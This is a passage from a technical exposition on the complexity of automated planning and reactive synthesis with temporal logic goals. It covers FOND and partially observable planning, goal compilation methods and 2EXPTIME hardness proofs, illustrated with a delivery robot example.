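If any plan exists, there is one that consists of a finite lead-in followed by a loop, so a planner never needs to write down an infinite list of actions. The product has finitely many pairs, so a run that passes through marked states infinitely often must visit at least one marked pair infinitely often. The planner can follow the run up to its first visit to that pair, then repeat the part between the first and second visits forever, and the resulting run also succeeds.

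Suppose the robot must keep returning both to the charger and to room B. From the hall, it can go to the charger room, back to the hall, to B and back to the hall. These four actions form the loop, and no lead-in is necessary. In general, the lead-in and the loop can both be exponentially long, as in the binary counter example.

To find such a plan, the guessing machine follows a run until it guesses that the loop starts at the current pair, which must be marked. It stores a copy of the pair and accepts if the run later returns to it. The copy takes only *n* + *m* more bits, and checking that the run meets every "until" in turn takes a few more, so planning for LTL goals is also in PSPACE.

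### The same goals on an explicit map

When the world is described compactly, temporal goals leave the complexity class of planning unchanged because searching such a world is already so hard. The goal language does affect the complexity when the world is given as an explicit map, which lists every state and every step.

A nondeterministic machine can decide whether a route leads from one place to another on such a map by guessing each step, storing only its current place and the number of steps taken. For a map with a million places, each of these numbers takes 20 bits. The class NL consists of the problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve in memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length, and it is contained in P. Reachability on an explicit map is NL-complete.

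Planning on the same map becomes much harder with temporal goals. A robot that must visit every room on a floor exactly once has to solve the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-complete. For each room *r*, the formula needs only F r, which requires the robot to visit the room, and ¬F(r ∧ X F r), which forbids it from being there at two different moments.

In 1985 Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved that deciding whether an explicit graph has a path that satisfies an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete. The hardness proof again encodes a Turing machine, but now in the goal. The machine from the previous section has 20 control states, 3 symbols and 1,000 tape cells. Each cell contains either a plain symbol or a symbol with the head over it in one of the control states, which gives 63 possibilities. The graph has one node for each possibility and one for a separator, and every node is connected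 to every node, including itself. It therefore has only 64 nodes and 4,096 connections, but its paths include every possible sequence of cell contents, almost none of which describe a valid run of the machine.

The formula picks out the sequences that record a real computation. One complete description of the tape, with its separator, takes 1,001 moments. What a cell contains after one step of the machine depends only on what it and its two neighbours contained before. For every three neighbouring contents a, b, c, the formula therefore includes a condition of the form

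G((a ∧ X b ∧ X X c) → X¹⁰⁰² d),

where X¹⁰⁰² stands for 1,002 nested "next" operators and d is what the middle cell must contain one step later. Further conditions fix the initial tape and require that the machine eventually accepts. (Once it halts, it repeats its last configuration forever.) A longer tape requires a longer formula, but the graph stays the same.

| Description of the world | Reachability goal | LTL goal |
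|---|---|---|
| Explicit | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Compact | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Richer goals therefore do make planning harder, as the first row shows. The same is true in a compact world if the world stays fixed while the goal grows. With the 64-node graph fixed, planning for LTL goals is PSPACE-hard in the size of the goal alone, whereas for reachability goals the planner only has to search a fixed list of reachable states.

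In the second row, combining the two difficulties does not raise the complexity class, because the memory for the goal is added to the memory for the world. The product has at most 2ⁿ × 2ᵐ = 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ pairs, which is still exponential in the length of the input.

On an explicit map, the time to search the product is roughly proportional to the size of the map multiplied by the number of automaton states. Doubling the map roughly doubles the time, and adding one more temporal part to the goal can double it too. Planning for a short temporal goal on a large explicit map therefore takes fairly little time.

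### Compiling temporal goals into ordinary ones

Planning for temporal goals and planning for reachability goals are both PSPACE-complete, so the first problem can be translated into the second in polynomial time. This translation is useful because the fastest planning programs accept only goals about the final state. They are fast largely because of heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal.

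Baier and McIlraith add one new fact to the world for each state of the nondeterministic automaton. The fact for automaton state *q* is true when some run of the automaton on the trace so far ends in *q*. Every action gets extra effects that keep these facts up to date, and the new goal is to make the fact for some accepting state true. Because the facts record all the runs at once, the planner doesn't have to guess which run to follow.

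The automaton for a temporal goal can be exponentially larger than the goal itself. For the goal F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ, which means "achieve each of these at some point", the automaton has 2ⁿ states, or 1,048,576 for 20 subgoals. Baier and McIlraith avoid this by building a separate two-state automaton for each subgoal and requiring all of them to accept, which takes 40 states in total for 20 subgoals.

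They tested the method on 16 tasks in a robot world, using the heuristic planner FF. They compared it with TLPLAN, which discards plans as soon as they violate the goal but has no heuristic. FF solved 13 tasks and TLPLAN solved 10 before running out of memory. On the hardest task that both solved, FF took 0.07 seconds and TLPLAN took 17.52, but FF's plan had 32 actions and TLPLAN's had 14. TLPLAN took 0.40 seconds when the researchers added advice by hand. The automata had between 2 and 37 states, about as many as the formulas had symbols, so the exponential growth did not appear with these goals.

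Torres and Baier, in *Polynomial-Time Reformulations of LTL Temporally Extended Goals into Final-State Goals*, remove the exponential worst case by using an *alternating* automaton, which can be in several states at once and accepts only if all of them lead to acceptance. It needs roughly one state for each part of the formula, so a set of its states corresponds to a list of open obligations like those in the table above. They prove that the translation is sound and complete, so the new task has a plan exactly when the original one does.

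The new facts record one run of the automaton instead of all its runs. According to *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (Pereira, Fuggitti et al., 2023), the translation leaves the nondeterministic choices to planning time. The planner makes these choices through bookkeeping actions: after every move in the world, it must meet each open obligation or pass it on to the next step. The task description stays short, but the plans get longer and the planner has more choices to search through.

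In their experiments, Torres and Baier found that their method had both strengths and weaknesses. It seemed much faster than earlier methods on some classes of formulas. In *TIDE*, Suprun, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) reran both translations with the planner LAMA, limiting each search to 30 minutes. The table gives total times for some of their blocks world tasks. The first two tasks come from Torres and Baier's test set. In the others, the planner has to build a tower and then rebuild it in reverse order.

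| Task | Baier and McIlraith | Torres and Baier |
|---|---|---|
| Problem b04 | 42.7 s | 5.6 s |
| Problem a05 | no plan within the limit | 5.7 s |
| Tower of 8 blocks | 0.5 s | 523 s |
| Tower of 9 blocks | 0.5 s | no plan within the limit |
| Tower of 25 blocks | 576 s | no plan within the limit |

Torres and Baier's translation solved all 15 blocks world problems in the test set, and Baier and McIlraith's older one solved 11. On problem b04, the older method spent nearly all its time on the translation, a step that took the newer one 0.2 seconds. But the older method was faster on average in the other two worlds of the test set, and the newer one could not handle towers of more than eight blocks. For the towers it did solve, the newer method's plans used the fewest possible block moves. With eight blocks, its plan had 30 moves and the older method's had 64.

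Once a tower has more than 16 blocks, each additional block roughly doubles the older method's time. The reason may be the length of the condition for moving from one automaton state to the next. This condition lists the position of every block, and the bound Baier and McIlraith give for their translation is exponential in the condition's length. The number of automaton states probably isn't the reason, since a goal of the form "first this, then that" needs only three, however tall the tower is.

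Suprun and colleagues ran these tests to evaluate their own planner, TIDE, which uses the automaton differently. TIDE picks a promising path through a deterministic automaton and gives each step of the path to an ordinary planner as a separate small task. If a step fails, it tries another path. It solved every tower task with up to 25 blocks in under a second, but it slowed down on tasks the researchers designed to make it change paths often. Translating a formula into a deterministic automaton can take doubly exponential time, but in the tower tasks where they timed this step separately, it took TIDE 0.002 seconds at every size.

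## Reaching a goal state when the world can respond

Richer goals left planning in the same complexity class when the world was predictable and had a compact description, but unpredictability raises the class even for reachability goals, the simplest kind. Planning for these goals goes from PSPACE to EXPTIME when actions can have several outcomes, and to 2EXPTIME when the agent also sees only part of the state.

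### Plans that branch

A FOND task is like a STRIPS task, except that an action can have several possible effects. *FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) defines an action as one precondition and a finite set of effects, each with an add list and a delete list.

If people move the two doors of the delivery robot's charger room and regulations keep at least one open, each of the robot's actions has three possible outcomes: only the east door is open, only the west door is open, or both are open.

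A fixed list of moves fails if somebody shuts the wrong door, so a plan for getting from room A to the charger has to branch. One such plan is to go to the hall and then use whichever door is open.

Such a plan is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each state. A reachability goal does not depend on how the agent reached a state, so the agent can choose its action from the current state alone. De Giacomo and Rubin note that if any strategy is guaranteed to reach the goal, then some policy without memory is too.

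Cimatti, Pistore, Roveri and Traverso distinguish three guarantees in *Weak, strong, and strong cyclic planning via symbolic model checking* (2003):

- A *weak* plan has a chance of success: at least one possible run reaches the goal.
- A *strong* plan is certain to succeed: every possible run reaches the goal.
- A *strong cyclic* plan may repeat itself, but every state it can lead to still offers a way to the goal under the same plan.

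### Working backwards from the goal

To find a strong plan, a planner starts with the set of states that satisfy the goal. It then adds every state in which some possible action has all its outcomes in the set already, and repeats until it finds nothing to add. In symbols, with T₀ the goal states and *s*[*e*] the state that effect *e* produces from *s*,

Tᵢ₊₁ = Tᵢ ∪ {*s* : some action *a* possible in *s* has *s*[*e*] ∈ Tᵢ for each of its effects *e*}.

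The robot's world has four places and three door settings, so 12 states.

| Layer | States added | Action |
|---|---|---|
| T₀ | 3, with the robot in the charger room | none |
| T₁ | 3, with the robot in the hall | enter by a door that is open |
| T₂ | 6, with the robot in A or B | go to the hall |

The last column is the plan. The robot's starting state in A is in the second layer, so the plan needs at most two actions, whatever people do.

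Without the regulation, there are four door settings and 16 states. The first layer adds only the three hall states with an open door. When the robot is in the hall with both doors shut, it can wait, but people may leave the doors shut. Going to the hall from A or B may lead to that state, so the procedure stops at seven states and the robot has no strong plan from A.

A planner can often store these sets without listing every state in them. If preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, extra true facts never hurt, so the planner only needs to store the smallest winning sets of facts. For the hall, these are {inHall, eastOpen} and {inHall, westOpen}, which also cover the state with both doors open. Aminof and colleagues built their planner on this idea and tested it on 222 strong-planning tasks and 47 others. In every domain it solved at least as many tasks as the leading planners,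 though it was slower on small and medium-sized tasks and faster only on large ones.

### Trying again until it works

Without the regulation, the robot can still go to the hall, wait while both doors are shut, and enter as soon as one opens. This plan is strong cyclic because a door may open each time the robot waits.

A robot's plan to retry an action until it works succeeds if outcomes are *fair*, which means that if the robot takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome also occurs infinitely often. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, gives the example of throwing a die until it shows six. If every side has some chance of coming up, the plan succeeds with probability 1, although no number of throws is sure to be enough. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) points out that when each action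 has a cost, the total cost of a plan with a loop can be arbitrarily high even though the plan is guaranteed to succeed.

Finding a strong cyclic plan requires a different procedure. Suppose the hall also has a goods lift, which takes the robot either to the charger room or to a basement with no way out. The algorithm in Rintanen's *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions* begins with the set of states from which some run reaches the goal, which excludes the basement. It then removes states from which no plan can reach the goal without risking a step outside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The hall stays in the set because the robot can wait for a door instead of taking the lift. If both doors were always shut, the lift would be the only route, so the algorithm would remove the hall, then A and B, which lead only to the hall.

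Whether it is reasonable to assume fairness depends on who or what determines the outcomes. Dice are fair in this sense, but a person who wants to keep the robot out can hold both doors shut forever. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) describes strong planning as treating all actions as adversarial and strong cyclic planning as treating them all as fair. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) likewise compares strong plans to winning against an adversary and strong cyclic plans to winning against nature.

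If no strong plan exists and nothing is known about fairness, the agent can use a *best-effort* plan, one that no other plan beats. One plan beats another if it succeeds against every environment behaviour that the other does, and at least one more. Aminof and colleagues build a best-effort plan by following a strong plan from every state that has one and a weak plan from the rest. A best-effort plan always exists, and finding one has the same complexity as strong planning.

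### Full observability: EXPTIME

Deciding whether a strong plan exists is EXPTIME-complete, as is deciding whether a strong cyclic plan exists. In *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, Littman (1997) proved the corresponding result for worlds with probabilistic outcomes.

The upper bound comes from working backwards from the goal. With *n* facts, the planner can list all 2ⁿ states and build the layers in time proportional to the size of that list. Halving the plan, which kept classical planning in PSPACE, no longer works because the runs of a branching plan can be in exponentially many different states after half the steps, and listing them would take exponential memory.

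The lower bound rules out a polynomial-time method. Its proof uses *alternation*, a generalization of nondeterminism that Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer introduced in *Alternation* (1981). A nondeterministic machine needs only one successful choice, but an alternating machine also has control states in which all its choices must succeed. A branching plan has the same structure, since the planner needs one good action but has to succeed for every outcome.

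Chandra and colleagues proved that alternating machines with polynomial memory can solve exactly the problems that ordinary machines solve in exponential time. An ordinary machine can simulate an alternating one by listing its exponentially many configurations and marking the accepting ones backwards from the end, much as the planner builds its layers.

For the other direction, an exponential-time computation can be written as a table with one row per step and one column per tape cell. The table is too large to store, but a position in it takes only two numbers of polynomial length. To check that a cell contains *d* at a certain step, the alternating machine guesses what that cell and its two neighbours contained one step earlier, checks that these contents produce *d*, and then checks all three guesses in the same way. At the first row, it compares the guess with the input. If the original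 claim is false, any three guesses that produce *d* include a false one. The same holds at each earlier step, so at least one line of checks reaches a false guess about the first row, which the comparison with the input detects.

Rintanen's proof encodes an alternating Turing machine as a planning task, extending the construction that represented a Turing machine with one fact per cell and symbol. When the machine needs only one choice to succeed, each choice becomes a separate deterministic operator, but when every choice must succeed, the choices become the possible outcomes of a single operator. A strong plan exists exactly when the machine accepts.

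A machine that runs forever doesn't accept, but a strong cyclic plan may assume that such a run never happens. To handle plans with loops, Rintanen adds a binary counter of *n* + 1 facts that records the number of actions, and makes the goal require that the count has stayed below 2ⁿ, so that loops cannot help.

Reaching a goal state is therefore provably intractable in an unpredictable world, whereas in a predictable one it is only presumed to be. If the plan may take only polynomially many steps, the problem Littman studied is PSPACE-complete. This matches another result of Chandra and colleagues, that alternating polynomial time equals polynomial space.

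### No observability: EXPSPACE

Suppose instead that the robot's door sensors have failed. The robot is in the hall and nobody will touch the doors today, but it knows only that at least one is open. If it tries an open door, it moves into the charger room. If it tries a closed one, it stays in the hall. Once in the charger room, it stays there whatever it tries.

| | Only east open | Only west open | Both open |
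|---|---|---|---|
| Start | hall | hall | hall |
| After trying the east door | charger | hall | charger |
| After trying the west door | charger | charger | charger |

Two actions are certain to succeed, although the robot never finds out which door was open. Since the robot sees nothing, the plan cannot branch and is again a fixed list. This is *conformant planning*.

To find such a list, the planner must track a *belief state*, the set of all states the world could be in. Each row of the table is one belief state. With *n* facts there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of states. The 16 sensible states of the robot's world give 65,536 possible belief states.

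In *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* (1999), Haslum and Jonsson proved that conformant planning is EXPSPACE-complete. The upper bound follows the argument for classical planning, with belief states in place of states. An action turns one belief state into exactly one other, so a shortest plan never visits the same belief state twice. For n facts, a guessing machine needs 2ⁿ bits for the current belief state and about 2ⁿ more to count steps. One belief state takes 128 kilobytes with 20 facts and about 10⁹⁰ bits with the 300 facts of the hospital wing.

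The lower bound requires simulating a Turing machine with an exponentially long tape, so the task cannot have a fact for every cell. Rintanen represents only one cell, the *watched cell*. The initial state does not specify which cell this is, and the plan cannot depend on it. The facts record the control state, the head's position, the watched cell's position and the symbol in it. A machine with 20 control states, 3 symbols and a million cells needs only 63 facts, because 20 bits are enough for each position.

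Every operator assumes a certain symbol under the head. This assumption is checked only when the head is on the watched cell, where the operator can be applied only if the cell contains that symbol. If a plan ever assumes the wrong symbol for a cell, it gets stuck when started from an initial state in which that cell is the watched one. A plan that works from every initial state must therefore simulate the whole tape correctly.

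Haslum and Jonsson's own proof encodes a nondeterministic automaton as a planning problem. Each action feeds the automaton one letter, and the goal is for it to end in a non-accepting state whichever transitions it takes. A plan is then a word that the automaton rejects, and the belief states are the sets of automaton states that the subset construction would produce. The automata also have counters with limits written in binary, which makes the problem EXPSPACE-hard.

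The difficulty depends on operators whose effects vary with the state, such as trying a door. Haslum and Jonsson show that if every operator is deterministic and has the same effect in every state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, no matter how little the planner knows about the initial state.

### Partial observability: 2EXPTIME

Suppose the robot has a camera that shows only the east door, people can again move the doors, and the regulation applies. When the robot arrives in the hall, the camera's observation splits the robot's belief state in two. If the east door is open, the west door may be open or shut, and the robot goes in by the east door. If the east door is shut, the robot can infer that the west door is open.

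Rintanen proved that planning with partial observability is 2EXPTIME-complete. For the upper bound, the planner treats each belief state, the set of states the world could be in, as a single state of a larger, fully observable world. An action produces a set of possible next states, and the environment then picks one of the possible observations, leaving only the states consistent with it. The planner works backwards through this larger world in time polynomial in the number of belief states. With n facts there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ belief states, or about 10⁷⁷ for only eight facts.

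The hardness proof combines the two earlier ones. An alternating machine with an exponentially long tape can solve everything in 2EXPTIME, by the same table argument with larger numbers. Rintanen encodes it as follows:

1. The task hides a watched cell, so that the plan has to assume the right symbol at every step.
2. Where one successful choice is enough, the plan picks among deterministic operators. Where all choices must succeed, one operator has them all as outcomes.
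3. The agent sees the control state, the last symbol written and the last head movement, which is enough to tell which outcome occurred. It never sees the watched cell.

A branching plan then matches an accepting computation of the machine.

Loops again cause a problem, and this time the counter has to reach a doubly exponential number, which takes exponentially many binary digits. Rintanen's task checks only one of them, the *watched digit*, and hides which one it is from the plan. When a binary number goes up by one, exactly one digit changes from 0 to 1, and all lower digits change from 1 to 0. Before each step, the plan must name the digit that changes to 1. Suppose the number is 0011, so the third digit from the right should change to 1. If the plan names the second, it fails when that digit is watched, because it is already 1. If the plan names the fourth, it fails when the third is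 watched, because all digits below the named one should be 1 and the third is 0. Since any digit could be the watched one, the plan has to count correctly.

These results all concern certain success. If a plan only has to succeed with, say, 90 percent probability, planning without full observability is undecidable.

### How much the goal language accounts for

The goal in every cell of the following table is a plain reachability goal, and each problem is complete for the class shown.

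| What the agent sees | Deterministic actions, known start | Deterministic actions, several possible starts | Nondeterministic actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | PSPACE | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| Nothing | PSPACE | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Part of the state | PSPACE | EXPSPACE | 2EXPTIME |

With a known start and deterministic actions, the planner can work out every later state in advance, so sensors give it no new information. If there are several possible starts and actions are still deterministic, observations can only split the set of possible states, and the pieces together never contain more states than the initial set. The planner can therefore store all the pieces in exponential memory, which is why partial observability alone does not raise the complexity to 2EXPTIME.

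Reactive synthesis from LTL specifications is also 2EXPTIME-complete. It differs from classical planning, which is PSPACE-complete, in having both a richer goal language and a world that can respond, so the goal language alone may not explain the gap in complexity. Planning for reachability goals is already 2EXPTIME-complete without any temporal logic when the world is unpredictable and partly hidden. Temporal goals also don't always make planning harder. Rintanen's paper on infinite executions shows that keeping a condition true forever, or returning to a goal state infinitely often, is EXPTIME-complete with full observability and 2EXPTIME-complete with partial observability, the same as reaching the goal once.

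The goal language still matters, because the two 2EXPTIME results concern growth in different inputs. In planning with partial observability, the doubly exponential growth comes from the description of the world. If the world stays fixed, so does its number of belief states, and a new reachability goal adds little work. In synthesis, the growth comes from the formula. De Giacomo and Rubin prove their 2EXPTIME lower bound for LTLf goals in a fully observable world that permits every action and every outcome, so the world adds almost nothing to the difficulty.

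## Reactive synthesis from linear temporal logic

In reactive synthesis, the input is a single formula that covers both the goal and the rules of the world. Whoever writes it also divides its facts into *inputs*, which the environment sets at every moment, and *outputs*, which the system sets. A strategy chooses the outputs based on the inputs so far. It *realizes* the formula if the resulting trace satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. In *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, Pnueli and Rosner (1989) proved that deciding whether some strategy realizes an LTL formula is 2EXPTIME-complete.

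FOND planning is a special case. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, treat the agent's actions as outputs and all other facts as inputs, and describe the domain with simple formulas. For the delivery robot, one of these could be

G((inHall ∧ eastOpen ∧ goEast) → X inCharger),

which means that going through the open east door always takes the robot from the hall to the charger room. The robot's position counts as an input because the world determines it.

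### Church's problem

The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957 for circuits. Given a logical condition that relates a circuit's outputs to its inputs, the task is to construct a circuit that always meets it, or to show that none exists. Early work used a logic that can make statements about arbitrary sets of moments. J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber published the first solution in 1969, and Michael Rabin found a simpler one in 1972. In *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis*, Vardi credits Rabin with the insight that a strategy is a tree. Each node is labeled with the outputs the system chooses there and has one branch for every combination of inputs. If the only input is whether the east door is open, the tree has 1,024 branches after ten moments. The strategy works if every infinite branch meets the condition.

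These methods always give an answer, but their worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Every LTL formula has an equivalent in the older logic, so they could already solve Church's problem for LTL in principle. Pnueli and Rosner gave a far faster algorithm.

Earlier researchers had built programs from temporal formulas by checking whether the formula is *satisfiable*, meaning that at least one trace satisfies it. One such trace is enough if the program controls everything, as a planner does in a predictable world, but not if somebody else controls the inputs. An example from Filiot, Jin and Raskin's *Antichains and Compositional Algorithms for LTL Synthesis* fits the robot if it controls a warning light and people control the east door. The formula light U eastOpen requires the door to open eventually and the light to stay on until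 then. Many traces satisfy it, but no strategy realizes it, because people can keep the door shut forever. The formula F eastOpen → (light U eastOpen) is realizable because it requires nothing if the door never opens, so the robot can just leave the light on.

Other formulas are unrealizable because they require knowledge of the future. *Temporal Synthesis for Bounded Systems and Environments* (Kupferman, Lustig and colleagues) discusses a formula of the form G(light ↔ X eastOpen), which requires the light to show now whether the door will be open at the next moment. *Synthesis of Designs* (Pnueli, 2006) says such specifications require clairvoyance and distinguishes them from inconsistent ones such as g ∧ ¬g, which no trace satisfies.

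Realizability also depends on the order of moves within a moment. The robot can realize G(light ↔ eastOpen) if it sees the door before it sets the light, but not if it has to set the light first. Below, the system moves first unless stated otherwise.

For every formula φ, either the system has a strategy that guarantees φ or the environment has one that guarantees ¬φ. This can fail if the environment has limited memory. Suppose people must leave the door either open forever or shut forever. The robot cannot guarantee G(light ↔ X eastOpen), because it must first set the light before seeing the door. But people cannot guarantee that the formula fails, because whichever option they choose, some setting of the light satisfies it. Kupferman and colleagues show that for every limit on the environment's memory, there is a formula that neither side can guarantee to win.

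Rules about the environment can go into the formula as the left side of an implication. For the regulation that keeps one of the two doors open, this gives

G(eastOpen ∨ westOpen) → G F charger.

A system could in principle satisfy such an implication by making its left side false. According to *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, the system cannot force this if the environment can keep the rule whatever the system does, as people can with the doors. In that case, a strategy for the implication exists exactly when some strategy achieves the goal against every environment that keeps the rule.

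### From a formula to a game

The classical algorithm for LTL synthesis turns the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, then into a deterministic automaton, and then into a game between the system and the environment. The table gives worst-case sizes for a formula of length *n*, where *c* is a constant that may differ between rows.

| Stage | Size |
|---|---|
| Formula | *n* symbols |
| Nondeterministic Büchi automaton | 2ᶜⁿ states |
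| Deterministic automaton | 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ states |
| Game | one position per state of the deterministic automaton |

The first exponential comes from the sets of open obligations that appeared in planning for temporal goals, and the second comes from determinization.

Determinization is harder for infinite traces than for finite ones. Take F G charger, which requires the robot to eventually go to the charger and stay there forever. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton guesses when the robot has arrived for good, then enters a marked state that it can stay in only while the robot is at the charger. No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly these traces. If one did, the robot could stay at the charger until the automaton reached a marked state, leave briefly, return, and repeat this forever. The automaton would accept this trace even though the robot keeps leaving.

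Deterministic automata for infinite traces therefore need a different test for acceptance. In a *parity automaton*, each state has a number, its *colour*, and the automaton accepts if the largest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. For F G charger, two states are enough, one with colour 0 for moments at the charger and one with colour 1 for all others. The subset construction cannot build such automata in general. Pnueli and Rosner used Shmuel Safra's method, which produces automata of a closely related type whose states are trees of sets instead of single sets. Filiot and colleagues report that this method has proved very difficult to implement. They and others avoid it by limiting how often a run may pass through certain states, but the worst case is still doubly exponential.

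In the game, the system picks the outputs at each step, the environment picks the inputs, and the automaton moves to the one state that these choices determine. The system wins if the automaton accepts the resulting infinite trace. With *S* states and *d* colours, solving the game takes at most about *S*ᵈ steps. For LTL, *S* can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula and *d* singly exponential. Leaving out the constants, this gives

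(2 to the power 2ⁿ) to the power 2ⁿ = 2 to the power (2ⁿ × 2ⁿ) = 2 to the power 2²ⁿ,

so the colours don't add a third exponential.

A winning strategy in this game needs only the automaton's current state, which contains everything relevant about the past. The automaton's states serve as the strategy's memory, so every realizable formula has a strategy whose number of memory states is at most doubly exponential in the formula's length.

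### Synthesis on finite traces

In LTLf synthesis, the system also decides when to stop, and the trace up to that point must satisfy the formula. De Giacomo and Vardi proved that this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete too, but its algorithm is much simpler. The subset construction is enough to produce a DFA, and the system wins by reaching an accepting state. The backward procedure for finding strong plans then solves the game in time linear in the number of states, with outputs in place of actions and inputs in place of outcomes. The system can realize the formula exactly when the procedure, starting from the accepting states, reaches the initial state.

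*Multi-Property Synthesis* (Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2026) extends this computation to cases where no strategy can guarantee all the goals. Its algorithm works backwards through pairs of a game state and a set of goals, and a single run finds every combination of goals that the system can guarantee. Without the regulation about the doors, for example, the robot can guarantee a visit to room B but not to the charger.

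### Next x or next not-x

The second exponential would disappear if the system and the environment could play on the nondeterministic automaton. A formula with a single input shows why they can't. Let x mean that the east door is open, and consider

X x ∨ X ¬x.

The formula is true whenever there is a next moment, since the door will then be either open or shut. To realize it in LTLf, the robot only has to wait one moment before it stops.

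The nondeterministic automaton for this formula begins by guessing whether the door will be open at the next moment (X x) or shut (X ¬x), and it accepts only if the guess is right. In a game, one of the players has to make this guess. If the robot makes it, people can put the door in the opposite state. If people make it, they can pick X x and then shut the door. The robot loses either way, even though every trace with a second moment satisfies the formula.

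A deterministic automaton does not choose between x and ¬x. After the first moment, it is in a state that represents the set {x, ¬x}, from which it accepts if either one comes true. One of them will, whatever the door does next. The accepting state is winning, so working backwards, the state for {x, ¬x} and the initial state are winning too.

De Giacomo and Rubin describe the problem as a conflict between two kinds of nondeterminism. An automaton's guesses are "angelic" because it accepts if any of them succeeds, while the environment's choices are "devilish" because the system must handle all of them. Angelic guesses are safe only in a predictable world, where the planner also chooses the rest of the trace.

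### A claim that finite traces are easier

In September 2016, Baier, Camacho and co-authors published a note, *Finite LTL Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete*, which contradicted De Giacomo and Vardi's 2EXPTIME result. EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME are different classes by the time hierarchy theorem, so at least one of the two results had to be wrong. The new one looked plausible because it matched the complexity of FOND planning for reachability goals.

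Their algorithm runs on an alternating machine with polynomial memory, which would put the problem in EXPTIME. Like the guessing machine for predictable worlds, it stores a single set of open obligations. Leaving aside the bookkeeping for the end of the trace, each round goes as follows:

1. If no obligations are open, accept.
2. For every setting of the inputs, guess a setting of the outputs.
3. Check which obligations these settings meet and pass the others on to the next round. If an obligation has the form "α or β", guess which half to meet.
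4. Start the next round with the new set.

The environment moves first in each round, but this makes no difference for X x ∨ X ¬x, which has no outputs and depends on whether the door is open in the second round. In the first round, the machine's only obligation is the whole formula. It has to guess which disjunct will hold, so its new set of obligations is either {x} or {¬x}. In the second round, it has to succeed whether the door is open or shut, and either guess fails in one of those cases.

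| Obligation after the first round | Door open in the second round | Door shut in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| x | accepts | rejects |
| ¬x | rejects | accepts |

The algorithm accepts the formula only if some row has "accepts" in both entries. No row does, so it classifies a realizable formula as unrealizable. Each column contains an "accepts", but this means only that a correct guess exists once the future is known.

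The error is in the proof that the algorithm accepts every realizable formula. Baier and co-authors observe that a realizable formula has a successful finite run for each input sequence, and they combine these runs into a single tree. But two input sequences that start the same way share the first part of their path through the tree, where they may need different sets of obligations. In the example, the sequence where the door is open in the second round needs {x} and the other needs {¬x}.

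The algorithm works if, like the subset construction, it stores every set of obligations that its guesses could have led to. With *m* temporal parts, there can be 2ᵐ of these sets, so the machine needs exponential memory. Alternating machines with exponential memory solve exactly the problems in 2EXPTIME, so this gives the same upper bound as De Giacomo and Vardi's.

Camacho withdrew the note on 17 November 2016, two months after its first version appeared. The note also proved that the problem is EXPTIME-hard, which is compatible with the 2EXPTIME bound. In *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024) still give 2EXPTIME-completeness, both for LTLf and for an extension of it to infinite traces.

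### Why the cost is unavoidable

The proof that synthesis is 2EXPTIME-hard encodes an alternating Turing machine with an exponentially long tape, the same kind of machine that Rintanen used for planning with partial observability. According to *Reactive Synthesis* (2018), the formula requires the system to output the machine's successive configurations until the machine accepts. The construction below is one way to do this.

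The system writes out the tape one cell per moment, and starts again from the first cell after each step of the machine. Along with each cell's contents, it outputs the cell's number in binary, which takes 20 outputs for a tape of about a million cells. Short conditions ensure that the numbers count up correctly from zero. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) uses the same numbering to prove a different lower bound. Before each step, the system chooses which rule the machine applies if one successful choice is enough, and the environment chooses if all choices must succeed.

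The formula also has to ensure that each new description of the tape follows from the previous one. The hardness proof for planning on an explicit map did this with nested "next" operators, 1,002 of them for a tape of 1,000 cells, so a tape of a million cells would need more than a million. Here the formula checks at most one cell, which the environment chooses by setting an extra input, *objection*, right after the system writes that cell. The formula then compares it with the same cell and its two neighbours in the previous description.

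To pick out the right cell in the previous description, the formula compares cell numbers one binary digit at a time. As there is only one objection, the formula F(objection ∧ digitⱼ), evaluated at an earlier moment, is true exactly when digit *j* of the disputed cell's number is 1. An earlier cell therefore has the same number as the disputed one if

digitⱼ ↔ F(objection ∧ digitⱼ)

holds for each of the 20 digits. A further short condition ensures that the earlier cell belongs to the description immediately before. The length of the whole formula is polynomial in the number of digits, although the tape is exponentially long.

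If the machine accepts its input, the system can realize the formula by making the choices that lead to acceptance and writing every cell correctly. If the machine doesn't accept, the system must write some cell incorrectly to reach an accepting configuration, and the environment can object to that cell.

In Rintanen's proof, the plan had to simulate the whole tape correctly because it could not observe which cell was being watched. In synthesis, the system observes everything, but the environment objects only after the system has written the cell. Uncertainty about the future therefore forces a correct simulation, as hidden information did in planning. The same formula would not force one in a predictable world, because the planner would choose the whole trace, including whether and where an objection occurs.

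### Remembering every block

A smaller example shows how much a system may have to remember. The environment writes blocks of *n* binary digits, with # before and after each block. At some point it writes the marker $, followed by one last block. The system must then output yes if that block appeared before the marker and no otherwise. For example, if *n* = 2 and the environment wrote #01#11# before the marker, the correct output is yes if the last block is 01 and no if it is 10.

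De Giacomo and Rubin adapt this example from earlier work on automata. The main part of their formula is

F(# ∧ ⋀ᵢ₌₁..ₙ ((Xⁱ 0 ∧ G($ → Xⁱ 0)) ∨ (Xⁱ 1 ∧ G($ → Xⁱ 1)))),

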